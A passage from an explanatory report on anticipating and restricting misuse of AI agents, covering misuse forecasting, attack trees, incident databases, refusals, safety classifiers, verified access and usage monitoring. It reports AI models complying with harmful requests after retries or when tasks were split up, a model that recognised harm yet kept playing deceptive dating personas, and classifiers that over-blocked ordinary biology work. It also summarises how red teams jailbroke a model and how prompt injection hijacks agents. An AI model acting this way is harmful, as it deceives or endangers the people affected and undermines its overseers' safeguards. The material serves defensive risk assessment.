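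Neither list shows how confident its author was. Ten hits in 100 warnings is what one should expect if the first adviser gave each warning a 10 percent chance, but it would show serious overconfidence if the adviser called them all likely. Most of the historical drone warnings came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the confidence behind them was justified.

Some forecasters now make their predictions easier to check. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine falsifiable predictions about an attack it treats as still to come. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated the chance of an AI-related harm event and the money people will lose to cybercrime. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models update such estimates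 in near real time. It is too early to score any of these forecasts, but those that fail will remain on record.

### How AI agents differ from drones

The drone record is a poor guide to how fast misuse of AI agents will spread. Brundage and colleagues noted that people often reproduce new AI algorithms within days or weeks, whereas attackers may find hardware costly. The Islamic State had to buy, smuggle and modify every drone. Someone with one working agent can run ten with little extra effort, as long as they have enough accounts and computing power. Widespread misuse of drones followed the first misuse by only a few months, and the gap may be much shorter for AI agents.

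Stratfor's forecast was right about the West because an attacker with a drone still lacked munitions to drop from it, but an attacker with an AI agent that can break into a company's network may need nothing else. Biology is closer to the drone case, because beginners still have trouble in the laboratory even with AI.

A deployer of AI agents can usually keep central records of what its users ask for and what the agents do. It can use them to count suspicious accounts and revise its estimate every week, whereas a drone maker like DJI had to guess how many of its customers were soldiers. This should make it easier to predict who will misuse the agents and on what scale, at least a few months ahead. But a company has to know what to look for, and OpenAI at first built its detection around the misuse it expected. Records also don't help when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

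An agent's abilities can change after a customer starts using it. A deployer may replace the model behind an agent several times in a year, whereas a Phantom drone can lift no more after a year than it could when new. Users can also add abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and use other tools, can make a system more capable than the bare model and can produce help that the model alone would refuse to give.

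Drones also improve quickly. DeBree told Texas A&M University that new drone technology and countermeasures typically follow a six-month cycle. But an army has to build or buy each new drone, while an update to a hosted agent can reach every user, including malicious ones, overnight.

Evidence about AI therefore goes out of date quickly. The novices in Active Site's trial used models from the summer of 2025. Parry and colleagues report that most forecasters, after seeing how little those models had helped, still expected the success rate to rise if someone repeated the trial. The median forecast was 7 percent for a repeat in 2026 and 11 percent for one in 2030. Most people had expected similarly slow, steady improvement on the virology test.

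## Listing possible misuses before release

Forecasters have usually been right about the kind of misuse and vague or wrong about its timing and scale. A deployer that lists possible misuses before release should expect much the same. It can probably find most of the important kinds, but it will struggle to put numbers on them. The work has six steps:

1. List what the product can do, whatever its purpose.
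2. For each ability, name the cheapest add-on that would make it harmful.
3. List who would want to do that, and what stops them now.
4. Search past incidents that involved products with similar features.
5. Have outsiders try, including people with field experience.
6. Rank the results, and record each omission and the reason for it.

The example throughout is an invented office agent that reads and sends email, browses the web, and writes and runs small programs. Its deployer is about to offer it to 50,000 people, mostly in small firms, who will use it to answer customers, compare suppliers and tidy spreadsheets.

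### What the agent can do

The first list should contain only abilities, because describing a purpose already assumes an honest user. For example, "answers customers" should be listed as "can send any text to any address", "compares suppliers" as "can read any public web page and fill in forms", and "tidies spreadsheets" as "can run almost any small program".

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) provides headings that a deployer can use for the list, including internet access, computer use, code execution, and files and data. Its internet access heading includes "prompt injection", in which instructions on a web page take over the agent, and its files and data heading includes an agent deleting data without permission. Prompt injection is misuse by a stranger and the deletion is an accident, so the deployer should also ask what a dishonest customer would do under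 each heading.

The list should cover what the agent can do with its tools as well as what its model will say. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that refuses to describe malware but will run a command that downloads and starts it. Customers may also be able to connect more tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, warns that agents able to click through web pages or make phone calls could flood government websites or emergency lines. If customers can switch on a phone tool, the list should include its possible misuses, even if few customers will switch it on.

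### The cheapest missing piece

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to reach a harmful goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a burglar opening a safe, who can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. The burglar needs only one of these methods, so the attack costs only as much as the cheapest one. Some methods have several steps that must all succeed. To overhear the combination, the burglar has to listen in and also get the owner to say it, so the cost is the sum of both steps.

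For the office agent, one goal might be to make a firm pay a false invoice. The fraudster has to complete three steps, with these invented costs:

| Step | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who pays the bills | $200 | $1 |
| Write a convincing message | $50 | $1 |
| Get an email address that the firm trusts | $40 | $40 |
| Total | $290 | $42 |

The trusted address now accounts for 95 percent of the cost, so it is the add-on. But a dishonest employee of a real supplier, who is a legitimate customer like the Dallas police, already has a trusted address and can attempt the fraud for $2.

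Schneier's safe example also shows why the deployer should estimate the cost of the second-cheapest attack. The cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Raising that person's pay increases the necessary bribe to $80,000, but an attacker can then hire thugs to threaten the person for $60,000.

Software engineers also use misuse cases, which describe hostile tasks in the way that use cases describe ordinary ones. If a clerk normally asks the agent to chase unpaid bills, a misuse case might describe a fraudster asking it to chase a bill that never existed. Sindre and Opdahl proposed misuse cases in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* because ordinary use cases cover little about security. The technique dates from 2000, according to their 2008 review, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*.

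The evidence slightly favours attack trees over misuse cases. Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, had practitioners try both methods at their workplaces. Attack trees tended to help them find more threats, as in two earlier experiments with students, while misuse cases drew out more threats from the early stages of development. The researchers recommend using both. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis on one software team, also reports that misuse cases are easy to learn. However, a method that finds more threats may still miss the ones attackers will use.

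The method a team chooses can also determine which threats it notices. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three techniques on one system that uses generative AI. All three revealed that attackers could overload the same two processes, but one covered prompt injection more explicitly than another. Weak coverage of prompt injection would be a serious gap for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

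### Who would want it, and what stops them

Schneier points out that attackers differ in skill, money, access and willingness to take risks. They also face different obstacles. A fraudster may lack the time to write a personal message to each of a thousand firms. A jealous former partner may lack the patience to search through years of public posts, and an amateur hacker may lack skill. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon mainly lacks materials and laboratory experience. The office agent saves much time, supplies some skill and provides no materials, so it should help the fraudster and the former partner more than the person trying to make a biological weapon.

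Teams find it hard to imagine people who would misuse their products. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) studied people who build AI applications by writing instructions for a language model. In early interviews, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harm while building. In a later study of 42 people, most began with ways the product could fail, such as giving a wrong summary, rather than ways someone could misuse it.

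Several tools use language models to help list possible harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes one called AHA!, which writes short stories about possible harms, tailored to the different people a system might affect. AHA!'s creators evaluated it by interviewing responsible-AI researchers. Those interviews can show whether experts like the stories, but not whether a team using them would miss fewer harms.

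Farsight shows developers news about related incidents while they write instructions for a model. It also proposes uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. Wang and colleagues gave 14 people Farsight, 14 a simpler version and 14 a written guide based on existing resources. Participants listed the harms that a text summariser might cause, without help, before and after trying their tool or guide on another product. On average, the Farsight group listed 2.42 more harms the second time, the group with the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and the guide group listed 0.14 fewer. Both versions of Farsight also prompted people to consider misuse more than the guide did. But raters did not judge the harms listed the second time to be more likely or more severe.

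ExploreGen proposes uses for a given technology across 46 areas of life and labels each with its risk category under the EU's AI Act. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, tested it on facial recognition with 25 practitioners. Its list included 96 percent of the uses they had found in a review of research, and compliance experts judged 94.5 percent of its risk labels correct. The 96 percent figure covers only uses that researchers had already written about, which are easier to find than new ones. More than half of the uses fell into the law's high-risk or prohibited categories, yet developers who had not seen the labels thought most of them only slightly risky for society. A deployer therefore shouldn't rely on its developers alone to judge how risky a use is.

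ExploreGen also discards uses that its language model labels "unlikely", including those it labels as having no practical value. This removes nonsense, but it could also remove the misuses most worth listing, so someone should read the discarded uses. Using a bomb-disposal robot to deliver a bomb would have sounded unlikely in June 2016, a month before Dallas police did it.

A team may get more from AI if it first writes its own list of misuses and then asks a model what is missing. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten workshops with 54 people for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026). Teams with AI help produced 48 percent more ideas about a chatbot companion, but that count includes benefits and remedies. They listed 96 risks, compared with 80 for teams without AI. For a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, they listed only slightly more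 risks, 46 compared with 42. The risks people thought of were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's focused on the model's capabilities. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

Fully automatic lists have a weaker record. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into standard categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to rely on. A deployer today should get better suggestions than these tests imply, because some of the eight models were small and ExploreGen used GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed.

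### What has already happened

Most attackers copy earlier attacks, so past incidents are a good source of likely misuses. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects published failures of language-model applications and classifies them from the deployer's perspective. The most common harm to the organisations was damage to their reputation. That finding is useful for persuading managers, but a list based on reputational damage would give little weight to a stalking victim whose case got no press coverage.

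The difficulty is deciding which of several thousand incidents are relevant to a new product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that ranks them. It contains 2,034 incidents from a public archive and 10,443 AI products from the website Product Hunt. A language model, GPT-4o, describes each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the area of use and the target users. RiskLens then calculates how relevant an incident is to a product:

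relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text·s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 otherwise. s measures how similar their descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The weights β come from training on 40,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. Sharing a type of technology has the largest weight (1.178), followed by sharing an area of use (1.058).

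Suppose the office agent's deployer compares two incidents whose descriptions are equally similar to the agent's. One involved a coding agent and matches on type of technology and deployment setting, which adds 1.178 + 0.859 = 2.037 to its score. The other involved an ordinary customer-service program and matches on area of use and type of output, which adds 1.058 + 0.762 = 1.820. RiskLens would rank the coding-agent incident higher, which seems right because criminals have already used a coding agent for extortion.

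Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens on 50 products that were not in its training data, against a simpler program that compared only the text of the descriptions. GPT-4o, which was not told which program had made each suggestion, preferred RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2 percent). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler program suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge. On 150 products from the following twenty months, RiskLens won 85.3 percent of comparisons.

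These win rates are less impressive than they look because GPT-4o supplied both the training ratings and the verdicts, so RiskLens may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the judgements, which matched GPT-4o's in 86 percent of cases. That agreement is reassuring, but independent judges would have been better. The researchers later added 13 features, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the win rate rose to 91.4 percent. They had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the same concerns, so the two rates are not comparable.

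In a separate study, 21 people with AI experience drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have spent up to two hours thinking about risks might well prefer their second plan even without RiskLens. A harder test would be to hide all incidents after a certain date from RiskLens and see whether it could have warned the companies involved. Even a system that passed this test could not retrieve the first case of a new kind of misuse.

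### Letting outsiders try

Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving internal and external challengers the explicit goal of finding flaws. For the office agent, useful outsiders would include a fraud investigator, a professional security tester, an accounts clerk and someone who works with victims of domestic abuse. They should test the agent with invented victims before they see the deployer's list, so the list doesn't steer them. Schneier advises giving an attack tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

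Listing possible misuses does not always require security experts. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* tested bow-tie diagrams, which place an unwanted event between its causes and its consequences. Graduate students with no experience of security modelling did about as well as security experts when the task was well defined and the system familiar. With a new general-purpose agent, the task is poorly defined and the system unfamiliar, so field experience probably matters more.

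Outsiders find more with AI help, but they still miss things. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), people tested the security of a system, some using language models and others working without them. Those with models made 15.3 findings each on average, compared with 5.6 for the others. As a group, they made 104 different findings, compared with 62. But 16 findings came only from the unaided group, including ten of high severity and one critical. Any two groups of people would find some different things, so AI may not be the reason for all 16. The result still supports asking some testers to work without AI.

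### Ranking the rows

A deployer with a long list of possible misuses and limited time can rank them by multiplying three estimates: the number of cases a year, the harm in each case, and the uplift, which is the share of the harm that would not have happened without this agent. The numbers below are invented. They express harm in money because the ranking needs a common unit, though money is a crude measure of what stalking does to someone.

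| Misuse of the office agent | Cases a year | Harm per case | Uplift | Added harm a year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email takes over the agent and extracts a firm's files | 20 | $50,000 | 0.9 | $900,000 | 1 |
| A user sends false invoices | 100 | $20,000 | 0.3 | $600,000 | 2 |
| A user breaks into another organisation | 5 | $500,000 | 0.2 | $500,000 | 3 |
| A user stalks a former partner | 50 | $10,000 | 0.4 | $200,000 | 4 |
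| A user plans a chemical or biological attack | 0.001 | $1 billion | 0.1 | $100,000 | 5 |

Now suppose that one estimate of the number of cases is wrong by a factor of ten and everything else is right.

| Row with the error | Estimated cases | True cases | True added harm | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by email | 20 | 2 | $90,000 | 1 | 5 |
| False invoices | 100 | 1,000 | $6 million | 2 | 1 |
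| Break-ins | 5 | 50 | $5 million | 3 | 1 |
| Stalking | 50 | 500 | $2 million | 4 | 1 |
| Chemical or biological attack | 0.001 | 0.01 | $1 million | 5 | 1 |

The highest total is only nine times the lowest, so a single error can move the top row to the bottom or any other row to the top. The deployer should treat rows within a factor of ten of each other as roughly tied.

Errors of this size are plausible. In the Farsight study, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the likelihood and severity of harms, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the seven co-wrote the study, so even colleagues may disagree about almost every row.

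If the deployer can detect misuse, it will soon notice some errors in its estimates. It should see about eight cases of false invoices in the first month if that estimate is right, and about 83 if it is ten times too low. The deployer can't correct the estimate in the weapons row this way, because such attacks are too rare. Before release, it makes sense to review any misuse that could kill many people, whatever its rank, and then to correct the estimates for more common misuses as evidence comes in.

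Barrett and colleagues suggest that the deployer decide which doubts to investigate first by considering how much each could change the conclusion, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also show that being confident about a whole list requires even more confidence in each item. In part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk, seven claims all had to be true, so 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each claim. By the same arithmetic, a deployer that wants to be 95 percent sure that all five rows are acceptable needs about 99 percent confidence in each, if the rows are independent, and nobody could honestly claim that much confidence in numbers like these.

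### Recording the omissions

Every list leaves things out, and the reasons are often good ones. Writing them down lets someone else check them and notice when they stop being true. For the office agent, the record might contain these entries, each with a date and the name of the person who decided:

| Left out | Reason | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Fake product reviews | Little harm per case, and free tools write them equally well | Complaints exceed 50 a month |
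| Threatening phone calls | The agent cannot make calls | Anyone adds a phone tool |
| Guidance software for weapons | The current model fails outside experts' tests | The deployer changes the model |

Companies may hesitate to keep such a record because it could help prove in court that they foresaw a misuse. But without it, outsiders cannot tell a careful decision from an oversight, and the company's staff will have to start again with the next version.

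### How such lists go wrong

A long, careful list of misuses can still include only well-meaning users. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) draws on 774 AI cases to help teams anticipate harm, but it leaves out deliberate misuse, such as identity theft, because its subject is systems that fail in their intended use. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a deployer that used only its method would miss deliberate misuse too. The car industry's standard for foreseeable misuse, ISO 21448, also starts from the intended function and users. Its examples, as described in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025), include drivers who trust the automation too much or are too tired to watch it. A list has this fault if every row describes a customer making a mistake and none describes a liar,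 a thief with a stolen account or a stranger sending an email.

Other lists contain only spectacular harms, the kind that would make the evening news. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes deception and fraud among the harms it describes as already happening, but the office agent's 100 false invoices a year would probably never reach the news. A team can fill this gap by asking what the police, banks and support charities deal with every week.

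Teams may also make the mistake of judging each function separately. The office agent's browser reads public pages, its email tool sends messages and its code runner processes lists, and each seems harmless. Together they can research a thousand people and write a different false message to each. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even a careful review may not reveal how someone could repurpose an agent through a series of harmless-looking tasks. If each row names only one tool, the team has probably judged the tools separately. Three tools have seven possible combinations, which a team can check, but ten have 1,023, which is too many. It is easier to start from a harmful goal, as an attack tree does, and ask which tools would help to reach it.

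Finally, a list goes out of date when the agent gains abilities, which has probably happened if the list is older than the current model or the newest tool. In the RiskLens data, autonomous agents made up 1.0 percent of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18.0 percent of those added over the next twenty months, so many companies' lists may describe a chatbot that has since become an agent. The deployer should review the list whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or learns of a new kind of incident elsewhere. It should also set a fixed date for review. *How are AI agents used?* notes that coding agents can now build tools for other agents, so an agent could gain an ability that nobody at the company decided to add.

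## Restricting an AI agent and watching how it is used

After listing the likely misuses of its agent, a deployer has to decide which to block before release and which to watch for afterwards. In 2026 AI companies relied mainly on refusals, safeguard classifiers, verified access, regional blocks and withholding their strongest models. Again, most of the evidence on how well these measures worked comes from Anthropic itself.

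### Refusals

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. This works without identifying the user, and in every product that uses the model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plans for preventing misuse. Ideally, they would remove a dangerous ability from the model, but they write that this has so far proved technically elusive and might also damage useful abilities.

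Refusals mainly stop blunt requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. It also refused to profile people or write propaganda for two units that Anthropic associates with Iranian security agencies, but it still helped them build surveillance software. Claude first refused a user with ties to the Chinese police, but when the user tried again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Safeguards generally worked less well when users split harmful work into parts that looked harmless.

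Sometimes nothing in a conversation reveals the harm. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude could not see that the apps charged lonely people to talk to someone who did not exist. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did identify the harm, but Claude kept playing the part.

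Older models had a similar weakness. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models whether prompts were harmful and separately checked whether the same models would answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the prompts it had recognised as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check for harm can therefore catch requests that a model would otherwise answer.

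Restrictions hurt honest users whose requests sound dangerous. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose cannot prove to the model that she is a nurse, but if the model accepted every such claim, it would be easy to fool.

### Safeguard classifiers

A classifier can check requests separately while the user is working. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which had strong classifiers and was for the public, and as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model.

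Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers aimed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
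| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, reading logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately has its classifier block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people.

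The blocks affected biology users most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so people who wanted help with a laboratory result or their homework were switched to a weaker model. In August, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85 percent fewer of these switches in its tests. In September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promised programmers about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the security classifiers. Some of that second reduction came from a policy change that let the public model search for software flaws. Anthropic did not publish the totals, so readers cannot tell from these percentages how many honest users are still blocked.

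A hidden restriction is worse for users than a visible one, because they may blame themselves for a poor answer or trust it. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against using it to develop advanced language models. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the safeguard visible.

The classifiers seem to have stopped some determined people. They limited a biologist who was studying bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills into its own model but gave up. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. This is good evidence that the classifiers worked, but also that strong safeguards at one company can drive misuse to another with weaker ones.

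Anthropic also found no hacking operations that used Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. This is weaker evidence, because the public could use Fable for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic could count only the operations it detected.

A deployer also needs to know what a classifier doesn't cover. Fable's security classifiers cover fraud and scams only when they involve malware or hacking, though other classifiers may catch some of the rest. The deployer of the office agent in the previous section expects false invoices to be one of its main problems, so it should ask its supplier before release whether the classifiers would catch them.

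### Why single requests look ordinary

Buying parts for a weapons programme involves the same emails as buying parts for a hospital. The Moscow procurement manager wanted German magnetometers, instruments that measure magnetic fields, and claimed that the customer needed them for civilian biomedical work. A request for a price can't confirm or disprove that claim. Whether the trade is legal depends on who finally receives the goods, and a buyer with something to hide leaves out the real recipient.

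Research is ambiguous for a different reason, since harmless and harmful work may involve the same scientific steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. People who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for, so a classifier is unlikely to work it out from one of their questions. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

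Anthropic saw this problem in two projects on venoms and toxins, in which its biology classifier blocked almost nothing. The company had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, but the users in these projects were professionals studying new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only to users it has vetted.

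### Verified access for professionals

Verified access lets approved professionals do work that a classifier would block for everyone else. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber for computer security. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned in April to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and was moving from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI writes in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. Anthropic has one programme for security professionals and another for life scientists.

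Applicants give up privacy and time. OpenAI requires individuals to provide a government identity document and, since September 2026, to log in with a physical device called a hardware passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes it harder for a thief to use an approved person's account. A self-taught researcher without an employer may struggle to prove a professional need. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States.

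These checks establish who somebody is, and sometimes where they work, but not what they will do. The Dallas bomb squad would have passed any of them. One of the data thieves in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the thief had also broken into and extorted. Those payments would look like good references on an application form. There is little public evidence of how often approved users abuse their access, because the programmes are so new. But approved users have given their real names, which should deter some people and would help investigators.

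### Regional blocks

Anthropic's blocks on countries such as China, Russia and Iran stop people who won't bother to get around them. They also simplify enforcement. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to prove that they meant harm.

Organised users still gained access, much as armies got around DJI's geofencing and sales suspensions. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second set. Many other people in blocked countries buy access from resellers.

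Blocking those countries denies honest people there a useful tool. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The block also drives people to dishonest resellers. One group sold cheap "Claude" access that was really another model, and stole its customers' login details.

A rule about nationality is even harder to apply than one about location. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

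### Withholding the strongest models

A company can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic explained in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work, because of a large increase in the model's abilities. The most recent version is also restricted to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

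Withholding a model prevents strangers from misusing it through an ordinary account. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although seven Chinese laboratories had tried to copy its public models. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model tried more than a dozen ways to get it and failed. But withholding a model also denies it to everyone who would have used it well, including small organisations that need to find their own security flaws before an attacker does. If competitors are close behind, it delays misuse only for a limited time.

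All these restrictions depend on the company keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, it can't suspend people who run their own copies or read their suspicious requests, because the requests never reach it. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less. If the developer regrets the release, it can take down its own copy but, like ArduPilot's creators, can't delete everyone else's. It should therefore test for misuse before publishing the weights, assuming that users will remove any safeguards.

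Open weights let honest users keep their data on their own machines and continue working if a company changes its terms. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, also mention the argument that open-weight models offset their danger by making society more resilient. This argument is most plausible in computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws.

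### Measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard

How much work it takes to beat a safeguard is a more useful measure than whether it can be beaten at all. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could turn that measure into an estimate of risk. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a realistic route to serious harm. A red team then tries to get useful answers to them while the developer records how long each person spends and how many requests succeed.

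The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for other weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time it would take to get a replacement, which a second team measures.

The next question is how many attackers would put up with the extra work. The simplified example below uses invented numbers and assumes that everyone who spends the necessary time succeeds.

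| Situation | Days of work needed | People a year willing to spend that long | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 100 | 10 | – |
| Agent without safeguards | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Safeguards that take 30 days to defeat | 90 | 12 | 2 |
| The same safeguards after someone publishes a way around them | 62 | 29 | 19 |

The safeguards can fail, but they are still valuable here because 30 days of extra work uses up most of the 40 days the agent would have saved. The last row shows why one test before release isn't enough. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep testing after release, and the developer to fix weaknesses or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a limit set in advance.

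The hardest number to estimate is how long attackers are willing to work, and it has to come largely from expert judgement. The method also concerns novices with less than $30,000, so a good result offers little reassurance about a state's intelligence service. To compensate for attackers who put in more effort than testers, Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, and keeping them separate from the people who built those safeguards.

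Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that his team got Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions within a few hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent. These testers are among the best in the world, so most criminals would need longer, but two days is a short time for a professional gang. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Davies had described progress towards one, so both statements can be true.

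Some failures matter much more than others. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic reasoned this way when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, the failure that prompted the government's order. Weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also causes more false alarms in routine programming.

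Fixing the most useful jailbreaks first makes sense, but a jailbreak's score on this scale can fall for a bad reason. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's score will also drop if competitors release more dangerous models, even though nobody is safer.

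### Noticing uses nobody listed

Classifiers are built to detect kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of. To find other kinds, a company has to examine how people use the agent, ideally without reading everyone's conversations.

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for monitoring how people use its AI. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title. Clio drops groups that are too small, so that one person's unusual conversation doesn't become a topic. Staff can browse the topics and spot unexpected ones. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, though each conversation looked harmless by itself. It also revealed false alarms, such as those raised by innocent questions about fighting in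 fantasy games.

Clio reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it. Software still processes what people wrote, a summary may include a detail it should have left out, and a few authorised safety staff can trace suspicious groups back to accounts. The minimum group size also weakens safety monitoring, because a lone attacker with an original idea may never be part of a group large enough to appear.

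Investigators can follow up individual accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Investigators looked further because the application described civilian research that would take place at a military institute. They discovered the platform that was serving dozens of biologists in blocked countries. A company that only counted blocked requests would have missed the platform.

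Such investigations are much more intrusive than Clio, and they can expose the private data of people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic found that Chinese AI companies were secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude. As a result, its investigators saw names, email addresses and company data from people who had never chosen to use Claude.

Investigators also need records, which many business customers do not want an AI company to keep. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. Anthropic said it wanted to look for patterns of misuse, which it cannot do if it discards each request after answering it. Customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced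 a similar policy the month before.

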